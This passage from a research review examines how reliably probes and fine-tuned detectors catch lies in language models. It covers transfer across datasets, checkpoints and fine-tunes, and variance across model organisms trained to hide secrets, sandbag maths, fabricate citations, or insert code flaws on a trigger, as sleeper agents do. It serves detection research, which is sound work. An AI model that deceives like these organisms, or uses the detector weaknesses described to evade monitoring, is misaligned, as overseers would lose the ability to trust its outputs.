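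The independent test with Apollo's data found a sharper drop in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their own training dataset, but averaged 0.468 across 30 cross-dataset tests. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging ranked the responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. This reversal occurred in two model families, so the datasets are a more likely cause than chance in any one model's training. The roleplaying set contains free dialogue and the sandbagging set contains multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format. The small models also read responses written by Llama-3.3-70B, so the test is a poor measure of how well probes detect a model's own lies.

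Detectors that aren't probes have similar trouble. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) pressured open models into lying in 12 settings, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge from a transcript whether the assistant had lied. Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

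Detectors transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. One trained on cases where models denied being able to handle ASCII art also worked on deliberately weak chess play, and both settings involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. But the labels are uncertain, since a second check with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. If some of the "lies" were confusion or a change of persona, mislabeling may explain part of the apparent failure to transfer.

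More varied training data helped in only one of the two studies. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several kinds of lies didn't improve performance on new kinds. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data and collapsed when the writing style changed, but training on several styles brought the mean AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had never seen. Adapting to a new style may be easier because the kind of deception stays the same. Across training runs, a probe's score on familiar examples could stay near 1 while its performance on other styles or lies varies considerably.

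### The sizes side by side

The AUROC figures in the table share a scale but measure different things: a gain from picking the best seed, a standard deviation and a drop between datasets. The other figures use different scales and can't be converted into AUROC differences without the underlying scores. The share of changed verdicts depends on how many scores lie near the threshold, the Gemini loss depends on the weights given to each kind of error, and the share of variance depends on which options the researchers tried.

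| What changed | What the detector looks for | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number format, same prompt | Sentiment, spam | Verdicts changed | 0.076% |
| Batch size or number format, different generated text | Sentiment, spam | Verdicts changed | 12.9% |
| Probe seed, best on validation against median | Cyber misuse | Reduction in weighted error | 0.008 mean, 0.003 median |
| Probe architecture | Cyber misuse | Weighted error | 0.064 to 0.025 |
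| Probe seed, best on test against median | 12 tasks, including truthfulness | Gain in AUROC | 0.011 mean |
| Split of the data | Correct answers | Standard deviation of AUROC | Below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models |
| Instruction pair | Deception | Share of AUROC variance | 70.6% |
| Layer | Deception | Share of AUROC variance | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | Deception | Share of AUROC variance | 2.5% |
| Type of lie, fine-tuned detector | Lies | AUROC | 0.95 to 0.70–0.75 |
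| Dataset, linear probes on 1B–9B models | Deception | Mean AUROC | 0.88–0.91 to 0.468 |

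## Does a probe still work on later checkpoints and fine-tunes of the same model?

Developers produce many versions of a model, including pretraining checkpoints, a chat model and later updates. If a frozen probe, one reused without refitting, worked on all of them, developers wouldn't need to refit it for each version. Between a base model and its descendants, frozen probes mostly keep ranking examples correctly, but a threshold chosen on one model or dataset can fail on another. Most of this evidence comes from probes for factual truth or harmful requests, and very little comes from probes for deception.

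### Why related models share a coordinate system

A probe trained on one model can work unchanged on another only if both models use their activation coordinates in roughly the same way. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the fine-tuned model mostly uses these coordinates as the base model does.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation for some text from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The frozen probe's score becomes

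$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = s(h) + w \cdot \delta$$

Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the score. If $w \cdot \delta$ is the same for every text, all scores move by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC then stay the same, but a fixed threshold flags more or fewer texts than before.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared the weights of the chat model Vicuna-7B with those of two LLaVA models, which other developers had built from it by adding image input. The weights of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, differed by about 0.03 on average, against 1.01 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B. The researchers also trained a probe on each head to tell answers that fit the supplied context from hallucinated ones. The probes' head-by-head accuracies correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between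 base models and their descendants. When the two models' probes used different datasets, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.64 within the Vicuna family and 0.04 to 0.08 with Mistral. The same heads therefore carry the signal in related models, but Choi and colleagues fitted new probes on every model, so a frozen probe might still fail on a descendant. Fitting the context is also a different property from honesty.

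Moving activations between models is a more direct test. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether statements were true and replaced some of one model's activations with another's. Activations from the base model almost always worked in its fine-tuned versions, which would be hard to explain if the models used unrelated coordinates. Activations from the fine-tuned versions often failed in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the base model's representations of knowledge and adds new ones, which a probe fitted on the base model was not trained on.

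### When a truth signal appears during pretraining

A probe fitted too early in training has no signal to detect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, four kinds of truth probe all reached AUROCs of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B with its pretrained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose an explanation for why training creates the signal. True statements tend to cluster together in text, as do false ones. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it tracks whether the text so far is reliable.

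They tested the idea on small transformers trained on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. The attributes were either both correct or both random. The models memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of the model, the mathematics shows where the signal comes from. The model compares the attribute it remembers with the one in the text, and the two partly cancel if they match. This makes the activation shorter for true sequences:

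$$\lVert v_{\text{false}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 = 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

The positive terms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the model writes subjects and attributes into the activation. A normalisation step then rescales every activation to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

In the models with several layers, the location of the truth signal varied between training runs. In some runs, it appeared at the first attribute and the model copied it to the second subject. In other runs, it appeared only at the second subject. A probe that reads the first attribute would therefore work in some runs and fail in others, even if every model predicted text equally well.

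Ravfogel and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on ordinary text. They gave it sequences of four factual statements, the first three either all true or all false. At each checkpoint they fitted a new probe to tell true contexts from false ones and measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
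|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The signal grew gradually in Pythia, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation produced it there. The late dip to 0.783 suggests that the choice of checkpoint can change the AUROC by about 0.05 even near the end of training, but the dip may be noise. The untrained model should score about 0.5 but scored 0.383, which suggests that errors of 0.1 are possible in this experiment.

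### Does an early probe work later?

Refitting a probe at every checkpoint shows when the signal is present, but not whether its direction stays the same. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both. They fitted probes for truthfulness and four other properties on 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated.

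They then took the difference of class means from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the chat model built from the final checkpoint. This technique, called steering, changes what the model writes. It raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong, from 39% to 73%. A direction computed from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%, so the direction from the halfway checkpoint still had much the same effect after the rest of pretraining and the chat training. But steering doesn't show how well the direction would rank true and false answers, and the team tested only one pretraining checkpoint this way.

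In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) use probes to estimate whether the current checkpoint will answer a question correctly, so that developers can follow training without running full evaluations. They report that probes trained on early checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus, two open model families, still make useful predictions on later ones without retraining.

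This only partly supports frozen honesty probes. The best design was a small neural network that reads several layers. On one OLMo checkpoint, it had an average AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe. The correct label can also change during training, because a later checkpoint may correctly answer a question that an earlier one got wrong.

A probe's accuracy can also stay stable while the activations change. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes for morally loaded wording on 37 early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The probes' accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations and measured how much each probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 60%. This tolerance kept changing after accuracy levelled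 off, but most of the change disappeared after correcting for the growing size of the activations.

The noise test was more informative about fine-tunes. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on three sets of text: moral stories, plain moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general text. The best probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in every case. Average noise tolerance was 6.94 for the stories and 7.38 for the general text, but only 5.63 for the plain statements. These averages are rough because the test used just five noise levels, but probes with the same accuracy on two fine-tunes may tolerate different amounts of further change.

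### From a base model to a chat model

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. Later stages train it to give better answers.

Du and colleagues tested whether truth probes still work after instruction tuning. They computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then used it unchanged as a probe on the developer's instruction-tuned version of each model. For comparison, they fitted a probe on the instruction-tuned model itself. They trained every probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

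| Test statements | Llama base, own probe | Llama Instruct, own probe | Llama Instruct, base probe | Mistral Instruct, own probe | Mistral Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
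| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

The base probe's accuracy differed from that of the instruction-tuned model's own probe by −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points on Llama and by −0.2 to +4.7 on Mistral. On a version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning, the difference was −0.4 to +2.2 points. The base probe did better than the model's own probe in 12 of these 18 comparisons. Accuracy varied much more between sets of statements than between the two probes.

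These results leave out a supervised fine-tune of Mistral, which Du and colleagues dropped because it did no better than guessing on these statements. The published comparisons therefore don't show how a frozen probe performs on such a model. The statements are also about simple facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about lies that a model tells for a reason.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests probes on sycophantic lying in base and chat versions of Llama-8B and Llama-70B. The researchers asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography in which an expert user gives a preferred answer. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts and definitions, detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both base models, but only 0.59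 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model.

The researchers refitted the probes on each model, so they tested whether the training recipe replicates. A probe fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the chat model might do better or worse. The pattern was similar in Qwen models. Because of this pattern, a developer who checks a probe only on factual statements after chat training could see almost no change and miss a large drop on sycophancy. Training probes on all the kinds of truth together restored high performance in the chat model, so the drop came from what the original probes had learned.

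Refusal directions transferred much less well than truth directions. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless requests and used them to steer Llama Instruct. Adding the model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Truth directions from either version worked about equally well for steering. Developers deliberately train models to refuse during post-training, which may be why the refusal direction changes more. Deception could be an intermediate case, because developers also try to make models honest during post-training.

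### Which stage and which tokens change most

Most of the change in direction may happen at the start of post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares several training stages of the Olmo models, using probe directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final reasoning model were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Laubrock also traced a change to supervised fine-tuning in two models with public checkpoints from every stage, but that change was in how well the models' answers distinguished human from AI writing.

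Laubrock's experiments suggest that it also matters which tokens a probe reads. Laubrock gave models a text followed by a question about it and swapped activations between checkpoints at selected tokens. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in answers, but swapping them at the tokens of the text did not. In a separate experiment, adding 2,000 labelled judgments of authorship to the fine-tuning data changed the answers but had little effect on probes that read the text.

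A probe that reads a finished statement may therefore keep working better after fine-tuning than one that reads the point where the model is about to answer. The evidence is mixed in earlier layers. When Laubrock repeated the exchange with true and false negated statements, the statement's own activations contributed below the middle layers, strongly in one of the four models tested.

### Eight successors of four base models

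The most detailed test of whether probes transfer without retraining concerns harmful requests, not honesty. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied each one to the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same base and to a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made each distilled model by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed.

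The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that contain similar alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. The test prompts always belonged to types that were absent from the training data.

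Tsatsos also measured the rotation of the safety direction, which is the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's. The safety direction points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Successor | AUROC of base probe | AUROC of own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
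| | | Instruct | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Instruct | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Instruct | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Instruct | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving a probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in either direction.

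On XSTest, a probe fitted on the successor did slightly better than the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors had become easier to classify, and the frozen probe showed only part of that improvement.

Some losses are larger than the averages suggest. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for each family, AUROC on the distilled Llama model fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events. The averages are also quite uncertain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math, the change was −0.003, with a 95% interval that extends down to −0.045. Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the test folds share most of their training data.

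Some of the transfer may come from wording that any competent model would represent. A classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes on the base models ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama probe was barely better than the text classifier on OR-Bench, so its transfer is weak evidence of a deeper representation of harm.

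### How much should a rotation cost?

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds serious, but a simple model predicts only a small loss. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in the successor's activation space, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance between their centres. The best linear probe points along the line between the centres, and its class separation is

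$$d'_{\text{own}} = \frac{D}{\sigma}$$

A frozen probe at an angle $\theta$ to that line sees only part of the distance, $D\cos\theta$. The clouds are round, so the noise along the probe is still $\sigma$. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{D\cos\theta}{\sigma} = d'_{\text{own}}\cos\theta$$

With the same AUROC formula as in the two-feature example, $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, this gives

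$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}})\right)$$

If the successor's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645. Multiplying by $\cos 30° = 0.866$ gives 1.425, and $\Phi(1.425)$ is about 0.92. The loss is small because the cosine falls slowly at small angles. At 60 degrees, the same formula gives an AUROC of 0.79.

On the distilled models, Tsatsos's frozen probes usually kept more of the separation than the angles predict, 88% to 98% compared with 82% to 86%. For Qwen2.5-Math, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.83 on the distilled model, and the measured value was 0.875.

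The likely explanation is that real activations don't form round clouds. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the successor's class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, the frozen probe's separation is

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

The angle between the two safety directions doesn't appear in this formula. Fine-tuning can rotate $\Delta$ substantially without changing $w \cdot \Delta$, as long as $\Delta$ changes only at right angles to the probe direction $w$. A logistic regression also doesn't point exactly along the difference of means, so the rotation of the safety direction is only a rough guide to the probe's misalignment.

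The loss looks even smaller because the changes of −0.011 to +0.027 compare the frozen probe with its earlier score on the base model, while the cosine formula compares it with the successor's own probe. Suppose the successor keeps the base model's class difference and adds a new component at right angles to it, which rotates the overall difference by 30 degrees. If the classes form round clouds, a frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the base model would still score 0.95 on the successor, even though it captures only 87% of the available separation and the successor's own probe would reach 0.97. Something similar probably happened here, since all eight successors were easier to classify than their base models.

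The evidence that probes beat the cosine prediction is still weak, because it comes from four distilled models and the intervals are wide. On the instruction-tuned models, the share was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two.

A rotation of this size is also not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. The weights of base probes and probes fitted on the distilled models had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.77, but the study didn't measure how much two probes fitted on the same model differ. Refitting alone can lower the similarity, as the resampled moral probes showed, so it may account for part of the difference.

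### Thresholds transfer badly

A frozen probe can keep roughly the same AUROC but produce more false positives at its old threshold. Tsatsos first used the logistic regression's default threshold, a score of zero. On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. A general upward shift in the scores would produce this pattern.

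Changing the dataset caused a larger problem. Tsatsos set another threshold for each base probe so that it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With the same thresholds, the probes caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because they gave those prompts lower scores. The language model was the same in both tests, so retraining did not cause this drop.

Apollo's method of setting the threshold on Alpaca chat partly solves the problem for deception probes. A developer can run the new model on the same chat and choose a new threshold without labelled lies. This corrects a shift that affects all scores equally, but it doesn't prevent false alarms like those on the OR-Bench prompts that only sound dangerous.

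## How much do detectors vary between models fine-tuned to lie?

Many tests of deception detectors use model organisms that researchers have fine-tuned to be dishonest. Repeating one such fine-tune with three seeds barely changed a probe's score, but the test was too easy to show whether the probe was stable. Changing the hidden behaviour or the format of the training data has changed scores more, but most of these experiments include only one run of each fine-tune, so the differences could be due to chance.

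### Three seeds of one dishonest fine-tune

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari trained the honest variant on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the dishonest variant on plausible wrong answers. Both were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Zolfaghari then averaged the activations over each text and fitted a logistic regression to separate the two variants.

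For Gemma-2-2B, Zolfaghari repeated the procedure with three seeds and fitted a new probe each time. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and reworded TruthfulQA questions. The column for the untuned model shows how well a probe separated the same kinds of text before fine-tuning.

| Seed | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Reworded questions | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
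| 42 | 1.000 | 0.9952 | 0.550–0.551 | 0.746 |
| 123 | 1.000 | 0.9944 | 0.556–0.568 | 0.720 |
| 456 | 1.000 | 0.9987 | 0.566–0.571 | 0.724 |

The MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 0.0022, and Zolfaghari concludes that the result is stable across seeds. MMLU scores varied more between architectures. The three larger models scored between 0.993 and 1.000, but Pythia-1.4B scored 0.913.

The standard deviation is this small partly because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The AUROC formula from the two-feature example gives a class separation $d'$ of about 3.59 for the weakest seed and 4.26 for the strongest, which is 19% larger. If two runs on a harder task differed in $d'$ by the same proportion, and the weaker had an AUROC of 0.80, the stronger would have 0.84.

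The untuned model's AUROC ranged from 0.720 to 0.746 even though its weights were the same every time, presumably because the seed also affected which examples the probe was fitted and tested on. That range is about six times as wide as the fine-tuned models' range on MMLU. A task where scores can vary this much without retraining would be a better place to look for seed effects than one where every run is nearly perfect.

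Every seed scored close to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating into another language and back. Each test had 106 questions, so sampling error alone is about 0.04, and none of the nine scores is clearly above 0.5. Results were therefore consistent across the three runs, both where they succeeded and where they failed.

The probe transferred to physics and history exams but, oddly, failed on a rewording of its own training questions. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the fine-tunes in the rewording test may have used different settings from those in the main experiment. If so, the low scores could partly reflect a change of model, not just the rewording.

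### A probe can detect the fine-tune instead of the dishonesty

In this experiment, the honest examples come from one model and the dishonest examples from another. Any two fine-tunes differ in many small ways, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about honesty. Let $\mu_H$ and $\mu_D$ be the average activations of the honest and dishonest variants for a given kind of answer. The difference that the probe can use is

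$$\mu_D(\text{wrong}) - \mu_H(\text{correct}) = \left[\mu_D(\text{wrong}) - \mu_D(\text{correct})\right] + \left[\mu_D(\text{correct}) - \mu_H(\text{correct})\right]$$

The first bracket compares wrong and correct answers within one model. The second compares two models on the same answers, and it includes every trace that fine-tuning left, even those unrelated to honesty. Such a trace is called a fine-tuning fingerprint.

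To measure fingerprints, Zolfaghari fine-tuned each architecture twice more, on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and trained a new probe to distinguish the two resulting models. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 from the first layer onwards in all five architectures. A fingerprint alone would therefore be enough for a probe to separate an honest fine-tune from a dishonest one almost perfectly.

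Zolfaghari compared the fingerprint direction with the honesty direction to see how much the two signals overlap. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.05 in every architecture. But removing the fingerprint direction raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error, by 4% to 23%, so the two signals were not fully separate.

The low cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because each pair of fine-tunes has its own fingerprint, and that of the honest and dishonest variants needn't point in the same direction as that of the control pair. A stronger test would fit the probe on the honest and dishonest variants from one seed, then apply it unchanged to the variants from another. The probe should still work if it relied on a consistent effect of dishonest training, but fail if it relied on accidental traces of the first run. Zolfaghari refitted the probe for every seed,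 so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The control can't show how fingerprints vary between seeds either. The published results for the three Gemma seeds are identical to the last digit, with a first-layer AUROC of 0.9919, a cosine similarity of 0.0479 and a log-loss increase of 23.3845%. Independent runs would almost never match so exactly, so Zolfaghari most likely ran the control once and listed the result three times.

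### A hundred fine-tunes of BERT

If one training run in five behaved differently, an experiment with three seeds would miss that behavior about half the time. A much larger experiment on the language model BERT shows what so few runs can miss, although it concerns the models' own answers rather than a detector of dishonesty.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test data, every run's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average.

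The team then tested sentence pairs for which counting shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Some runs had learned to treat shared words as proof that one sentence implies the other, while others had partly learned to use the grammar.

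The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the stress test's six main categories and unstable only on the sixth. A researcher who had left out that category would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. A test of deception detectors could similarly miss one unstable kind of lie.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study that sorted the 100 BERT models by whether training loss stays low along a path between their weights. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on the misleading sentences. Fine-tunes of the same pretrained model can therefore end up in different low-loss regions of weight space.

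Some of the spread between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between the trained models, using 1,000 fine-tunes of each of two BERT sizes on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. Real differences therefore account for about 7% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. The same training procedure can be stable at one size and unstable at another, and the raw spread between seeds can overstate how much the models differ.

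### Thirteen models with hidden behaviours

In the largest test of detectors on deliberately dishonest fine-tunes, Cooney and colleagues varied the hidden behaviour instead of the seed, training models to keep seven kinds of secret. Two models have information about the user's gender but deny having it, one deliberately fails maths questions in English, and one invents citations when asked about AI safety. The others promote themselves, avoid helping with anything that harms animals, or praise the work of Anthropic researchers.

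To build each organism, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's responses under it. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses, and the team then fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. They used two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. This left 13 organisms instead of 14, because one behaviour did not produce consistent enough lies on Qwen 3.5. The same training method may therefore produce consistent lying in one model but not in a closely related one.

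The team asked each organism directly about its secret, and also asked control questions that it had no reason to lie about. They compared four detectors:

- Apollo's probe reads activations across the response.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at the yes or no.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the response and uses the probabilities of the answers.
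- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole transcript, including the model's written reasoning.

The table gives medians for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
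| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained each of these detectors on every organism. The drop therefore means that the training recipe failed to replicate, and it can't be due to a frozen probe losing its alignment with the new model. The judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The two probes have the same median AUROC on trained lies, but very different balanced accuracies. Much of that gap probably comes from the threshold, which the team set on Alpaca chat for each detector. If the scores of honest and dishonest responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can reach is

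$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For an AUROC of 0.75, the limit on accuracy is 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe comes close to that limit at 0.65, while Apollo's probe is near chance at 0.52. A better threshold might recover some of the Apollo probe's loss, but even 0.68 would be far below its result on prompted lies.

It is harder to say how much the detectors vary from one organism to the next, because Cooney and colleagues chart results for three groups of organisms instead of listing a score for each one. The scores of all three detectors in the table dropped sharply in every group. Each combination of behaviour and starting model had only one organism, so a difference between two organisms could come from the behaviour, the starting model or chance.

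To help separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the fine-tuning, the team also gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the two gender secrets, without fine-tuning it. Apollo's probe already had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it was poor at detecting this kind of secret even before training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompts and dropped only on the fine-tuned versions. Two detectors can therefore have the same low score for different reasons, and retraining the model organism with new seeds would address only the fine-tuning cause.

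### Does the model believe the opposite?

A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might also have come to believe the claim or have learned to output the sentence automatically. In the last two cases, a lie detector is correct not to flag the statement, even though this counts as a miss under the researcher's labels.

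This can make a detector look unstable when it isn't. Suppose a share $q$ of an organism's supposed lies involve no contrary belief, and a perfect detector flags only the real lies. It catches $1 - q$ of the examples labelled as lies and makes no mistakes on the honest ones, so its measured balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{(1 - q) + 1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ were 0.2 in one training run and 0.6 in another, the same perfect detector would score 0.90 on the first and 0.70 on the second. Nobody has measured how much $q$ varies between seeds, so a comparison of detectors across several dishonest fine-tunes needs evidence of what each model believes.

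Cooney and colleagues kept only training responses in which the model's reasoning showed the belief. For some organisms, they also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should use feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, even if nobody has mentioned gender. The gender organisms applied the trained belief in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of held-out maths questions. A model can hold the belief and still score below 100%, because it can often give a suitable answer without using the belief.

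Older model organisms did worse. One that another team had trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

The choice of starting model also affects the labels. Llama-3.3-70B, a common base for such model organisms, falsely confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them. If a model's reports about itself are unreliable before any dishonest training, its later denials are hard to classify as lies.

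However, verifying models through their reasoning selects those whose beliefs are visible in it, which gives the judge an advantage and excludes the models that would be hardest to catch. The team also trained the models on reasoning that mentions the secret, so the reasoning could be partly a learned habit, which is why the tests on unrelated tasks matter.

### Sleeper agents

Much earlier, Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that a very simple probe worked on a series of deceptive fine-tunes. These models behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One version writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if the year is 2024.

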